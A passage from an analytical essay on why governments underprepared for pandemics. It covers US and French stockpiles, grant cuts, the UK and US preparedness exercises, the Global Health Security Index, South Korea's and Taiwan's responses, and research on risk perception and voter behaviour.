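Matching the president's request is a fairly low standard, because the White House had already weighed the stockpile against everything else it wanted. In its budget documents for 2019, the health department acknowledged that even the full request would not buy the quantities that experts recommended. One official told GAO that meeting every recommendation would cost billions of dollars more each year. When GAO compared the July 2021 inventory with the 2016 recommendations, most products fell short. By this measure the stockpile was underfunded even for the threats that were given priority. But nobody had worked out what the full list would cost, and any agency will fall short of a list that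 experts drew up without a budget limit.

Total spending on health emergencies was larger still, at $12.9 billion for fiscal year 2017 as estimated by Watson and Watson (2017) in *Funding and Organization of US Federal Health Security Programs*. About 10% was for pandemic influenza and emerging diseases, 13% for bioterrorism and 20% for radiological and nuclear threats. More than half went to general work, such as strengthening hospitals and developing drugs for several hazards, and some of that would help in a pandemic. *The pharmaceuticalisation of security*, a study of governments' growing reliance on drug stockpiles, puts US investment in civilian biodefense research at about $79 billion since 2001. The government keeps no official tally, so these totals depend on what the researchers chose to count.

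The pattern fits Mengesha and colleagues' view that governments prepare for the wrong event better than Wiener's view that people can't take rare catastrophes seriously. The last smallpox case occurred in the 1970s, and anthrax attacks have killed very few Americans, yet the government spent billions preparing for both. Officials evidently can act on a rare danger if they have a particular attack in mind and a particular product to buy, advantages that masks lacked.

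### Grants to states and hospitals

In January 2002, a few months after someone mailed anthrax to senators and journalists, President Bush signed a $2.9 billion bioterrorism bill. *Giants on Clay Feet*, a history of public health laboratories, reports that $1.1 billion of the money was for improving preparedness, disease surveillance and hospitals' ability to take in extra patients. Two federal grant programs continued this work.

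| Grant program | Peak | Fiscal year 2019 | Change | Change after inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State and local health departments | $940 million (2002) | $675 million | −28% | −48% |
| Hospitals | $515 million (2003) | $265 million | −49% | −62% |

Trust for America's Health's *Ready or Not* dates the peak in hospital funding to 2004. Greenberg (2020), writing for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, dates it to 2003 and gives $939 million for health departments that year. The sources probably differ because each program got almost the same amount in both years, so the table uses 2003. Starting from 2004 would only change the inflation-adjusted fall in hospital funding from 62% to 61%.

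In 2021 dollars, the grants to health departments fell from about $1.36 billion to $707 million, and the hospital grants fell from about $732 million to $278 million. This inflation adjustment uses the price index in the Congressional Research Service's stockpile figures. Greenberg similarly found that the two together fell from over $2 billion in 2003 to a little under $1 billion in 2020.

The hospital grants were the only federal money meant to prepare the health care system for emergencies, according to Sen-Crowe, McKenney and Elkbuli's *Public health prevention and emergency preparedness funding in the United States* (2020). A smaller program that brought hospitals, police and fire departments together to plan in 127 places has had no funding since 2011, according to *Healthcare Preparedness*.

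Budgets can fall from a peak for reasons other than neglect. In the early years, laboratories bought equipment and set up computer networks, and not all of these purchases had to be repeated every year. But laboratories also hired staff, whose salaries recur, and equipment wears out. The end of one-time spending can therefore explain a drop in the first few years better than a decline that lasted fifteen years.

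Hospitals became better prepared in at least one respect while the regular grants were shrinking. After the Ebola scare of 2014, Congress provided some extra money. In a government survey that Greenberg cites, about 70% of hospital administrators said their hospitals had been unprepared for a disease like Ebola in 2014, and only 14% said they were still unprepared three years later. The administrators were judging their own hospitals, and a hospital that is ready for one Ebola patient may not be ready for hundreds of people with a respiratory virus. They also warned that they would struggle to sustain the improvement.

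Grant funding clearly fell, but this is weaker evidence of neglect than the mask stockpile because the government never published how much funding was needed. Trust for America's Health asked for $824 million for health departments and $474 million for hospitals in 2020, but it is an advocacy group that seeks more funding as part of its work.

### France's billion masks

France built a far larger mask reserve than the US, then lost most of it. In March 2020 the health minister, Olivier Véran, said that the state had held 1 billion surgical masks and 600 million FFP2 respirators, which are roughly equivalent to N95s, in 2010. That was about 25 masks per resident, while the US purchase of 2006 came to about one for every two people. By early 2020 France had about 150 million surgical masks, including about 40 million in children's sizes, and no FFP2s.

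A French Senate inquiry, which reported in December 2020, broadly supports this account but shows that FFP2 respirators disappeared before the other kind of mask. In 2013 the government decided that employers, including hospitals, should buy the respirators their workers needed. The state let its FFP2s expire without replacing them and did little to check whether hospitals had bought any.

The stock of surgical masks lasted longer, and the state still had more than 700 million at the end of 2017. Many were old and had no expiry date. The public health agency had samples tested in 2018, and they no longer met the standard. The agency wrote off most of the stock. The health ministry ordered 50 million new masks, with another 50 million to follow if the budget allowed.

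Experts advising the agency had meanwhile estimated that a pandemic would require about 1 billion masks. By that estimate, France had about 15% of what it needed when COVID-19 arrived. But the ministry had never adopted the estimate as a target, and the senators found that it had pressed the agency to change the wording of the experts' report before publication. If the senators are right, the ministry tried to weaken the requirement when it could have met it.

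Money alone doesn't explain the French case either. Surgical masks cost a few cents each before 2020, so replacing several hundred million would have cost tens of millions of euros, a small fraction of the €662.6 million the 2009 vaccination campaign cost.

### Spending compared with the expected loss

The National Academy of Medicine's commission wanted its extra $4.5 billion a year to go to prevention, detection, preparedness and research. How well that program has to work to break even depends on the estimate of the loss:

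| Estimate of the expected loss | Loss per year | Share the program must prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Fan and colleagues, counting deaths and income | $500 billion | 0.9% |
| Earlier studies, counting income only | $80 billion | 5.6% |
| National Academy of Medicine | $60 billion | 7.5% |

The largest estimate is also the most uncertain. Fan and colleagues described the yearly probability of a pandemic worse than *s* with the curve

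*r*(*s*) = [1 + *m*(1 − *f*)*s*]^(−[1 + 1/(1 − *f*)]),

where *m* sets the scale and *f* the fatness of the tail. They estimated *f* at −2, which makes the exponent −4/3. For very severe pandemics, doubling the severity then lowers the probability by only about 60%. A curve like this has a finite average but an infinite variance, so the average over even several centuries of records can be far from the true one. The $500 billion is best read as a rough indication of scale.

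COVID-19 suggests that Fan and colleagues' estimate of 0.6% of income a year was not wildly exaggerated. *Global health 2050* estimates that the pandemic caused a loss of welfare, mainly from deaths, equal to 39% of the world's income in 2019. One pandemic of that size every 65 years would by itself cause an average loss of 0.6% of income a year. The two estimates are not fully independent, because Jamison and Summers worked on both studies and both studies put a money value on lost lives. Readers who reject that method can use the lower estimates in the table.

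Much less is known about how far preparation reduces the loss. The World Bank has estimated that bringing all countries' human and animal health systems up to minimum international standards would cost $1.9 billion to $3.4 billion a year and prevent at least 20% of pandemics. If those pandemics were typical in severity, the benefit would be $12 billion to $100 billion a year, depending on the estimate of the loss. But *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, which cites the World Bank's figure, states that there was no known quantitative study of how far existing US spending had reduced the danger. The 20% is an informed guess. With a loss of $500 billion a year, the commission's program would break even even if that guess were more than twenty times too high, but with a loss of $60 billion, the guess could be only about two and a half times too high.

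Averages may also hide the difference between moderate and severe pandemics. Severe pandemics account for about 95% of the expected deaths in Fan and colleagues' model. If preparation helped only in moderate pandemics, the program would have to prevent about 18% of the harm from them to break even on a loss of $500 billion. On a loss of $60 billion, with the same split between moderate and severe pandemics, it could not break even. The case for spending more depends heavily on preparation doing at least some good in severe pandemics.

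The same calculation can be done for the US alone. Fan and colleagues put the expected loss for rich countries at about 0.3% of national income, or roughly $55 billion a year for the US. In 2017, about $1.3 billion of federal health security money was meant for pandemics and emerging diseases, about 2.4% of that loss. Doubling this amount would have paid for itself if the added money prevented another 2.4% of the loss. That seems likely, since $20 million a year could have kept tens of millions of respirators in storage, but the case for spending more would weaken as officials ran out of such cheap purchases.

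### Pandemic insurance

Businesses also left the risk uninsured. In 2018 the insurance broker Marsh, the reinsurer Munich Re and the epidemic-modeling company Metabiota began offering a policy that would pay firms for income lost in an outbreak. They had found almost no buyers by the time COVID-19 appeared.

The All England Club, which runs the Wimbledon tennis tournament, was an exception. It reportedly paid about $2 million a year for 17 years for insurance that covered infectious disease, and received about $141 million after it canceled the 2020 tournament. The annual premium was about 1.4% of the payout, which would be a fair price if a pandemic stopped the tournament once every 70 years. Before 2020, the insurance was not an obvious bargain, since the influenza pandemics of 1957, 1968 and 2009 had not stopped the tournament.

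Weak demand for insurance doesn't prove that firms misjudged the danger. A pandemic hits most of an insurer's customers at once, so the insurer has to charge much more than the expected loss. Firms could also expect governments to rescue them, as many governments did in 2020. Some American firms may have thought they were already covered, although insurers had begun adding virus exclusions to standard business policies in 2006, after SARS.

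Poor countries had more reason to want pandemic insurance but less money to pay for it. In 2017 the World Bank arranged up to $425 million of cover for them by selling bonds and similar contracts to investors, who would lose money if a large outbreak occurred. Investors wanted more of the bonds than the bank had to sell, but donors had to help pay the premiums, so in this case it was easier to find people to take on the risk than people to pay for the cover.

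## What the exercises found and whether preparation would have helped

Spending on preparedness helps only if it buys things that work against the disease that arrives. Britain planned for influenza for years and then faced a coronavirus, so it may have made a reasonable effort and guessed wrong. The exercises that officials held before COVID-19 are good evidence on this point because they produced lists of what was missing while there was still time to supply it. These exercises rehearse an emergency, either by having people talk through what they would do (a tabletop exercise) or by having agencies act out their roles (a functional exercise).

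Officials kept holding exercises right up to the pandemic. *Module 1* (Hallett, 2024), the first report of Britain's public inquiry into COVID-19, charts 13 important ones held in the UK between 2003 and 2018. In five of them, officials imagined an outbreak of SARS or MERS, which, like COVID-19, are caused by coronaviruses.

### Exercise Alice

One of the five was Exercise Alice, which health officials held in London in February 2016, nine months after MERS broke out in South Korean hospitals. In the scenario, three patients with symptoms arrived at English hospitals, and the outbreak grew to 50 confirmed cases with about 650 contacts. The participants came from the health department, the National Health Service (NHS) and Public Health England, the agency then responsible for controlling infectious disease.

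Participants concluded that the early response would depend on trained staff, enough protective equipment and suitable beds. They asked how South Korea had coped and learned that it had quarantined about 17,000 people and checked temperatures at the border. They discussed whether Britain could house exposed people in hotels and whether the law allowed it to restrict people's movements. Some thought the practical answer was to ask people to isolate at home and have health specialists contact them every day.

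The exercise ended with 12 actions, including developing a MERS test with a plan for expanding its use, writing a briefing paper on the South Korean outbreak, and comparing the costs and benefits of quarantine and voluntary isolation. But no one was made responsible for carrying them out. The health department's top civil servant, Christopher Wormald, told the inquiry that the department had partly carried out some of them. It never produced the briefing paper or planned for quarantine. It had separately begun to study how East Asian countries ran quarantines, but paused that work to free up staff.

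Alice involved 50 cases, far short of a pandemic, so it shouldn't be treated as a forecast of COVID-19. But one official could have written a briefing paper in perhaps a few weeks, so neither the work involved nor the government's focus on influenza explains why nobody did. The main lesson had been available since 2005, when the Health Protection Agency reviewed the SARS epidemic and reported that contact tracing, quarantine and isolation at home could control such an outbreak without a rapid test, a vaccine or an effective treatment. In September 2020 the health department acknowledged that a fuller understanding of the Asian response might have helped it start building testing systems earlier.

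### Exercise Cygnus

Exercise Cygnus, in October 2016, was much larger. Over three days, more than 950 people from the health department, 12 other government departments, the NHS, local emergency partnerships and six prisons rehearsed a severe influenza pandemic. The scenario began in the seventh week of the pandemic, with up to half the population affected and between 200,000 and 400,000 extra deaths.

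The official report on the exercise listed 22 detailed lessons and concluded that Britain's plans and capabilities were "not sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic". Hospitals, social care and the services that handle the dead could not expand enough. Different bodies had planned separately, and some officials relied on their memories of the 2009 pandemic instead of consulting the plans. Hospitals intended to free beds by moving patients into social care, which would have needed much more support to take them. A part of the exercise held in Wales in 2014 had already exposed the weakness of social care.

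In February 2017, ministers on a National Security Council committee discussed pandemic influenza, which the prime minister, Theresa May, called the greatest risk the country faced. They agreed that officials should examine several kinds of pandemic, look at more radical ways to reduce transmission, and consider whether non-essential workers should stay at home. Hallett notes that nobody at the meeting mentioned the central conclusion of Cygnus.

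A new Pandemic Flu Readiness Board was supposed to finish the resulting work by early 2018, but its work plan left out all three of the ministers' requests. In August 2017 a senior official warned that the health department had not committed enough resources. In April 2018 ministers set out another year's work. The ministerial committee never met again, and the board did not meet between November 2018 and November 2019.

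By June 2020, after the first wave of COVID-19, the UK government had completed only 8 of the 22 lessons. Scotland kept its own count and had completed 14. The finished work included a draft emergency law for an influenza pandemic, which became the basis of the Coronavirus Act that Parliament passed within a week in March 2020. The government had also done some of the work on managing large numbers of deaths, but it had not finished planning how hospitals and social care would take in extra patients, and it had not revised its national pandemic strategy.

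Part of the delay came from Operation Yellowhammer, the government's planning for leaving the European Union without a deal. In January 2019 the Cabinet Office's emergency planners paused everything except no-deal preparations and a few essential tasks. Similar work stopped in Scotland and Northern Ireland. Former ministers Oliver Dowden and Michael Gove told the inquiry that Yellowhammer had also helped, because the government recruited about 15,000 staff whom it could later reassign. Other evidence showed that the government had built up stocks of medicines and learned more about supply chains.

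These benefits may well have been real, but the work on the lessons from Cygnus remained unfinished. Brexit was not the only reason for the delay, since the board had already missed its deadline before the no-deal work took over. At least 32 events since 2009 had also forced the Cabinet Office's emergency staff to set other work aside. Hallett concludes that the board would have finished late even without Yellowhammer.

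Few people outside central government knew enough about the exercises to complain. Only 8 of 42 local emergency partnerships took part in Cygnus, and the Royal College of Nursing and private care-home companies could not learn from its findings. The Local Government Association obtained the Cygnus report only after another organization went to court in 2020, and it didn't hear of Alice until 2022.

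### Crimson Contagion

The largest American rehearsal, Crimson Contagion, took place just before the pandemic, between January and August 2019. It began with discussions and ended in a four-day functional exercise. The final exercise involved 19 federal departments and agencies, 12 states, 15 tribal nations, 74 local health departments and regional coalitions, and 87 hospitals, according to HHS's *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (2020).

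In the scenario, tourists caught a new H7N9 bird flu in China and carried it home by air. The first American case appeared in Chicago, and the exercise began 47 days later. Forecasters expected 110 million Americans to fall ill, 7.7 million to need hospital care and 586,000 to die. In one respect the scenario was easier to handle than COVID-19 would be, because the government had effective antiviral drugs and a stockpiled vaccine that could serve as a first dose.

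The participants found three main problems:

- Nobody was sure who was in charge. A presidential directive allowed the health department to lead, but gave it no means of assigning tasks to other departments. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) had those powers in a natural disaster, but the law didn't clearly cover a pandemic.
- The health department didn't have enough money. It would need more than $10 billion as soon as a dangerous new influenza virus appeared, and Congress could take two months or more to provide emergency funds. Delay would hold up vaccines and let other countries buy the available supplies first.
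- The US couldn't make enough vaccines, drugs, needles, syringes or N95s. In a pandemic, imports would not fill the gap.

Smaller failures also slowed the response. Colorado asked whether it could use its federal preparedness grant during the emergency and never got an answer. Illinois and Chicago got only verbal permission, which wasn't enough to let them spend the money. States closed schools at different times, and participants weren't sure what the differences meant.

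HHS recommended that Congress and the White House consider a $10 billion emergency fund and that the government decide who would lead. But Robert Kadlec, the official who ran the exercise, signed the cover memo on December 9, 2019, and the report is dated January 2020. No government could have passed the laws or built the factories between then and the pandemic, so the lack of follow-up isn't evidence of neglect the way it is for Cygnus. The problems were older, though, and HHS had designed the exercise series because of difficulties in its responses to H1N1, Ebola and Zika.

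Much of what the participants predicted came true. Congress approved $8.3 billion in emergency money in early March 2020, about six weeks after the first confirmed American case. FEMA took over from the health department as the lead agency later that month. Hospitals and states competed with each other and with foreign buyers for masks. COVID-19 was not influenza, but that made little difference to these problems.

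Both Cygnus and Crimson Contagion started in about the seventh week of their simulated outbreaks. By then the virus was widespread, so participants could only practice living with it. Hallett found that no exercise anywhere in the UK had tested a pandemic-scale outbreak of a newly emerging disease, so nobody had rehearsed mass testing, mass contact tracing or a lockdown.

### Britain's 2011 strategy and the "wrong pandemic"

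British officials had reason to start so late in the outbreak, because their strategy assumed they could do little to stop the virus spreading in the earlier weeks. The health department published the strategy in 2011, after the H1N1 pandemic, and it was still the government's only pandemic strategy in 2020. It stated that containing a new influenza virus would almost certainly be impossible, either in the country where it appeared or once it reached Britain. It added that local measures might slow the spread a little, but that nobody should rely on them to gain time.

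In the worst case they planned for, half the population would develop symptoms and 2.5% of those people would die. For the 67 million people living in the UK in 2020, that comes to

67 million × 0.5 × 0.025 = about 837,500 deaths.

The government told local planners to be ready for 210,000 to 315,000 extra deaths in as little as 15 weeks, with perhaps half of them in three weeks. Under its pandemic strategy, healthy people would go on with their normal lives as far as possible, taking basic precautions. The government preferred voluntary advice to legal restrictions, which it kept for extreme circumstances.

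Hallett's best-known finding is that the UK "prepared for the wrong pandemic". Officials believed they could adapt the strategy to a disease such as SARS, but they had not worked out how. The strategy contained no plan for suppressing an outbreak, which means reducing infections enough that the epidemic shrinks, and too little guidance on matching restrictions to the severity of a disease. George Osborne, chancellor from 2010 to 2016, told the inquiry that the Treasury had made no plans for asking everyone to stay at home for months, and that he knew of no Western finance ministry that had.

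The government had a separate program for dangerous infections such as Ebola and MERS, with testing, contact tracing and isolation, but it was meant for small numbers of patients. The four English centers set up to treat airborne diseases normally had eight beds between them. Neither set of plans suited COVID-19, which was far too widespread for this program and was not influenza. When it arrived, the government virtually abandoned the 2011 strategy and improvised.

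Matt Hancock, the health secretary from July 2018, told the inquiry that planning for influenza was a smaller mistake than assuming that nobody could stop a pandemic. Hancock had an interest in blaming a document written before he took office, and he had left it in place for a year and a half. But his distinction is useful, because a government could try hard to limit the spread of a virus, or decide that containment was hopeless, whichever virus it had planned for.

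The assumption was more reasonable for influenza than for COVID-19. Influenza usually passes from one person to the next in about three days, which leaves tracers little time to find contacts before they infect others. SARS had spread more slowly, and people were most infectious after they became ill. COVID-19 was between the two. People could pass it on before they had symptoms, but contact tracing could still reduce its spread. Officials who generalized from influenza therefore gave up on measures that might have worked.

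Hallett's phrase can also mislead, because it suggests that Britain was ready for influenza. The Cygnus exercise had shown that it wasn't. Hallett accepts this and describes the country as ill prepared for any catastrophic emergency, let alone COVID-19.

### Did well-prepared countries have fewer deaths?

If preparation helps, countries that prepared more should have lost fewer people. In October 2019 the Nuclear Threat Initiative and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security published the Global Health Security Index, which gave 195 countries a score out of 100 for their ability to prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks, their health systems, their compliance with international rules and their general vulnerability. The US came first with 83.5 and the UK second with 77.9, compared with an average of 40.2.

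Both countries then had some of the highest death rates in the rich world in 2020, and researchers soon reported that the Index had failed. *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score*, from 2020, compared deaths per million up to July 1 that year with countries' scores on the Index and on evaluations organized by WHO, in which outside experts assess a country's defenses. Higher scores went with slightly more deaths, though the correlations were weak, at 0.31 for the Index and 0.37 for the WHO evaluations. Abbey, Khalifa and colleagues (2020), in *The Global Health Security Index is not predictive of coronavirus pandemic responses*, reached the conclusion in their title for the mostly rich members of the OECD. According to *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse*, a 2022 paper, most tests published by then had found that the Index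 failed, and several had linked higher scores to higher mortality.

Preparation is unlikely to have caused deaths. More plausibly, the early comparisons were unfair to well-prepared countries, partly because the virus reached well-connected countries in Europe and North America sooner than many others, so by July 2020 deaths had been accumulating there for longer. Those countries also had older populations, and COVID-19 was far more dangerous to older people.

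The third problem is that countries differed in how well they counted their dead. If two countries each lose 1,000 people per million, but one records 90% of the deaths and the other records 30%, the first will appear to have a death rate three times as high. Countries earn points on the Index for good laboratories and record-keeping, so those with the best scores also tend to record a larger share of their deaths.

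Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, found that the correlation between countries' scores and their deaths depended on the date. Among the larger EU countries and the UK, higher scores went with more deaths early in the pandemic (a correlation of 0.52). By the end of 2020 there was no correlation, and by July 2021 higher scores went with fewer deaths (−0.55). This is a small group of countries, though, and the change may partly reflect the epidemic's late arrival in eastern Europe, where scores and incomes were generally lower.

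*Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness*, a 2024 study, addressed the other two problems. It compared countries that had similar incomes before the pandemic, using deaths in the 300 days after each country's first case. It then corrected the counts for unrecorded deaths, and finally for age.

| How the study counted deaths | Death rate for each extra 10% on the Index | Margin of error |
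|---|---|---|
| As countries reported them | 3% higher | 7% lower to 14% higher |
| Corrected for unrecorded deaths | 7% lower | 17% lower to 4% higher |
| Corrected for unrecorded deaths and age | 10% lower | 19% lower to no difference |

The link was stronger in the first 100 days, when an extra 10% went with 16% fewer deaths after both corrections. Among the WHO evaluations, scores for detecting outbreaks had the strongest link. Jorge Ledesma and colleagues had reported in 2023 that higher scores on the Index went with fewer excess deaths (deaths beyond those expected in normal times) after similar corrections.

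These later studies are better than the early ones, and together they make it hard to claim that preparedness had no effect, but they don't establish how large the effect was. At 300 days, the margin of error on the fully corrected result includes no difference, although the result at 100 days is clearer. Researchers also have to estimate unrecorded deaths with statistical models, and a model that uses the quality of a country's health system as an input may create part of the apparent link between preparedness and deaths. Well-prepared countries may also differ in other ways, such as how much people trust their government.

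The US remains hard to explain. If the 10% figure held across the whole scale, a country with the American score would have had about 37% fewer deaths than an equally rich country with an average score. The US did much worse than that, partly because it failed to use the abilities for which it had scored well. The index measures what a country has, but not whether its leaders will use it in time. The US had excellent laboratories, for example, but the CDC's first test kits were faulty and the country could test few people until March 2020.

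### South Korea and Taiwan

The clearest evidence that preparation can work comes from two places that had recently faced a coronavirus outbreak. South Korea's 2015 MERS outbreak infected 186 people, most of them in hospitals, and killed 38. Afterward, as Hallett describes, the country added isolation beds, some in rooms with ventilators and dialysis, and built a network of public and private laboratories that could expand testing quickly. It also changed its laws so that regulators could approve new tests in an emergency and contact tracers could use phone and payment records.

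After the 2003 SARS outbreak, Taiwan set up a national command center for epidemics in 2004. In 2020 it restricted travel early, expanded testing, and quarantined people who might have been exposed. South Korea approved its first commercial COVID-19 test in early February. Later that month an outbreak centered on a church in Daegu infected thousands of people, and the country brought it under control without ordering everyone to stay at home.

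The results in the first year were very different from Britain's. The death rates below are approximate and come from official counts.

| | Earlier SARS or MERS outbreak | Rank on the 2019 Index | COVID-19 deaths per million by the end of 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | SARS, 2003 | Not ranked | 0.3 |
| New Zealand | None | 35th | 5 |
| South Korea | MERS, 2015 | 9th | 18 |
| Canada | SARS, 2003 | 5th | 410 |
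| United States | None | 1st | 1,100 |
| United Kingdom | None | 2nd | 1,100 |

The lessons of SARS and MERS don't fully explain why some countries did well. New Zealand had no such outbreak and did very well by closing its border and locking down early, which is easier for a remote island country. Taiwan is also an island, and South Korea's only land border is closed. Canada had a serious SARS outbreak in Toronto, followed by an inquiry that criticized its preparations, and still lost many more people than South Korea. Hallett's account of the two Asian responses relies largely on written evidence from Jeremy Hunt, who was Britain's health secretary during Alice and Cygnus and is not a specialist in either country.

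Even so, in 2020 South Korea used the capacities it had already built, and Britain lacked them. Public Health England had never planned to carry out mass testing or mass contact tracing. Wormald told the inquiry that the key difference was South Korea's ability to contain many more cases of a dangerous disease before its system was overwhelmed.

Containment ended in 2022, when the more contagious Omicron variant caused large epidemics in both places, but by then most people had been able to get vaccinated. By mid-2023 South Korea had recorded about 35,000 deaths, or roughly 700 per million, and the UK more than 225,000, or roughly 3,400 per million. South Korea's economic output also fell less at first, by about 1% in 2020, compared with about 10% in the UK.

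### Was it neglect or the wrong plan?

Mengesha and colleagues argue that preparations for one scenario rarely work well in another. The exercises allow a rough check of this claim. Much of what was missing in early 2020 would have helped against either virus.

| Missing or unfinished in early 2020 | Exercise that had exposed it | Would it help against severe influenza? |
|---|---|---|
| Spare capacity in British hospitals and social care | Cygnus | Yes |
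| American emergency money and a clear lead agency | Crimson Contagion | Yes |
| Enough protective equipment | Alice, Crimson Contagion | Yes |
| Testing that laboratories could expand quickly | Alice | Yes, but it matters less |
| Quarantine for thousands of people | Alice | Less, because influenza spreads faster |

The first three rows show failures to prepare enough. Officials had found these gaps while planning for influenza, or would have needed to fill them for influenza anyway, and a better guess about the virus wouldn't have filled them. The last two rows fit Mengesha and colleagues' view better, because a government expecting influenza had less reason to build mass testing and quarantine. Those measures also seem to have made the most difference in South Korea and Taiwan. Planning for the wrong virus may therefore have led to more deaths in Britain than failing to finish the preparations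 for influenza.

The two explanations partly overlap, though. Officials' attention had been drawn to a coronavirus, South Korea and quarantine during Alice, four years before COVID-19. They had a small-scale example of the right kind of event and didn't follow it up.

Hallett thinks investing in testing and contact tracing in advance would clearly have been worthwhile, but she doesn't estimate the cost of keeping such a system ready. A rough calculation supports her. The government expects to spend more than £376 billion because of COVID-19. If a pandemic that expensive comes once every 50 years, it costs about £7.5 billion a year on average, without counting the deaths. A system costing £300 million a year would pay for itself if it reduced that cost by 4%. The £300 million is only an illustration, but a system that worked nearly as well as South Korea's would be well worth the money even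 at several times that price.

The case for spending more on the existing plans is weaker. Between 2006 and 2013, Britain spent more than £400 million on Tamiflu, an influenza drug that was useless against COVID-19. Under the 2011 strategy, officials with a larger budget might well have bought more Tamiflu and more mortuary space. Some of the money would have gone to hospitals and protective equipment, where it would have saved lives, but nothing in the strategy would have led officials to build laboratories for mass testing.

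## Why fear did not produce lasting readiness

Frightened governments bought masks, vaccines and drugs, and their officials wrote long lists of what was still missing. A few years later, many of the masks had expired and much of the work to fill those gaps had stopped. Several explanations have been offered, and more than one may be right. They imply different government responses to COVID-19, so the years since 2020 help to tell them apart.

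### Quiet years outweigh written warnings

People make opposite errors about rare events depending on how they learn of them. Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004), in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, offered 100 students in Israel choices between pairs of gambles. Half the students read the odds. The others clicked two buttons as often as they liked, seeing one outcome per click, and then chose one button to play for real money.

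In one problem, students could lose 3 points for certain or take a 10% chance of losing 32. The gamble loses 3.2 points on average (0.10 × 32), so the certain loss is slightly smaller, like the premium on a fairly priced insurance policy. Among students who read the odds, 64% took the certain loss, compared with 28% of those who learned them by clicking.

Most students had clicked too few times to learn the odds. Across the problems, they typically tried each button about seven times, and an event with a 10% chance of occurring on each try has a 48% chance (0.9⁷) of never occurring in seven tries. About 78% of the students saw the rare outcome less often than its true odds implied.

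If a pandemic on the scale of 1918 has a 1% chance of striking each year, an official has about a two-thirds chance (0.99⁴⁰) of working for 40 years without seeing one. That official may well see milder pandemics, though. Someone whose career ran from 1957 to 2009 lived through three, none nearly as severe as 1918, and could reasonably have concluded that pandemics are manageable. But severe pandemics account for about 95% of the expected deaths in Fan and colleagues' model, and even experienced officials have usually seen only milder ones.

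Governments also had written warnings, which should have pushed them toward preparing. In later experiments, people read the odds first and then made the same choice repeatedly, seeing the result each time. At first they preferred a certain loss of 1 to a 1-in-20 chance of losing 20, but they switched to the gamble in fewer than five rounds. A finance ministry that reads an alarming report and then has several quiet years is in a similar position.

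Psychologists disagree about why people underweight rare events when they learn from experience. Craig Fox and Liat Hadar thought people were seeing too few cases, while Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, argued that small samples were not the only cause. In 2018 Dirk Wulff, Hertwig and a colleague pooled more than 70,000 choices by over 6,000 people. They found that small samples were the largest cause of the gap between choices based on experience and choices based on descriptions, but that some of the gap remained without them. If small samples are most of the problem, showing officials a few centuries of records should help.

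The students were playing for cents, though, and governments employ people to assess the odds. British officials put pandemic influenza at the top of their risk register, so at least on paper they hadn't underestimated its chance, yet they didn't finish acting on the lessons of Exercise Cygnus. The experiments better explain why politicians and the public lost interest than why informed officials didn't finish the work.

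### Voters reward help after a disaster

Politicians may neglect preparation because it wins no votes. The best-known evidence comes from *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009). The study compared votes in about 3,100 US counties, in the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004, with federal disaster spending in the three years before each one. It looked at changes within each county and removed nationwide swings, so a county that always votes Republican or often floods would not distort the result.

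Raising a county's relief from $1 to $10 per person gained the president's party about 0.8 percentage points of the vote there. At that rate, an extra vote cost about $27,000. Preparedness spending had no measurable effect on votes. Voters rewarded relief paid directly to individuals, such as compensation for lost crops, but not shared benefits such as clearing debris.

Healy and Malhotra also estimated what preparedness was worth. In their data, 1% more preparedness spending over two election cycles went with 0.105% less damage in the next cycle. Damage averaged $47 billion per cycle, and preparedness spending over two cycles averaged $670 million, so

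(0.00105 × $47 billion) / (0.01 × $670 million) = about $7.40

saved for each extra dollar. Some of the protection lasts into later cycles. After allowing for 4% interest and 6% wear a year, they put the total at about $15.

The margin of error on the 0.105% alone means the $15 could be anything from about $3 to $27. The $15 is also an average, and the next project funded would probably save less. The disasters were mostly floods, storms and earthquakes, so the $15 is not an estimate for pandemics.

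Other studies confirm that relief wins votes. Michael Bechtel and Jens Hainmueller, for example, found that aid after Germany's 2002 floods raised the governing party's vote by about 7 points in the affected areas. The claim that voters don't care about prevention is much weaker. In the three years before the 2004 election, the US federal government spent 53 cents per person on preparedness, excluding grants to fire departments, and $68 on relief. Voters could hardly have noticed so little spending on preparedness, so we can't infer much from their failure to reward it.

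*The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (Gilens, Mendelberg and Short, 2024) reports a 2021 survey of 2,932 Americans in which 69% chose prevention as the priority and 20% chose relief. The survey also described governors running for re-election who had raised taxes and cut other programs to pay for either prevention or relief. Spending on prevention gained a governor about three times as much support as spending on relief.

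Survey answers don't commit people to anything, so Gilens and colleagues looked for real votes. They found 11 disaster-prevention proposals that state legislatures put on general election ballots between 1990 and 2022. Voters approved 82% of them, compared with 75% of all proposals that legislatures put on ballots over a similar period. The sample is small, and legislatures may have waited for a recent disaster before asking voters. Still, Americans don't seem to oppose prevention when they are asked to vote on it. A smaller experiment, Kim's *Prevention or Relief?*, likewise found no evidence that people preferred relief.

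These results are compatible with Healy and Malhotra's because survey respondents are told that a governor has spent money on prevention, which voters in an actual election would rarely know. Politicians may also misjudge what voters want. According to the 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, state legislators typically think the public cares more about help after a disaster than about preparation.

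Results from other countries are limited, but Hartmann's *Do Voters Prefer Relief Over Preparedness?* found that people in rural Malawi did favor candidates who offered relief. Hartmann's explanation is that they doubted preparedness would work. That doubt is reasonable where earlier programs have failed, and better publicity alone wouldn't remove it.

### Worry and demands for spending

A person can be afraid of something without wanting the government to spend money on it. Friedman, a political scientist at Dartmouth, tested this before COVID-19 by asking 3,000 Americans to compare 100 risks in pairs. In some comparisons they chose the risk that worried them more, in others the one they thought kills more people, and in others the one they thought deserves more public money. The table shows where six of the risks ranked among the 100, using the figures in Friedman's supplement.

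| Risk | Worry | Priority for public money | Perceived deaths | Unfair to victims | Government's duty to protect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terrorism | 2 | 3 | 51 | 2 | 2 |
| Drunk driving | 5 | 23 | 7 | 6 | 30 |
| Biological terrorism | 9 | 14 | 85 | 9 | 5 |
| Pandemics | 23 | 37 | 82 | 15 | 19 |
| Food shortage | 43 | 7 | 59 | 14 | 10 |
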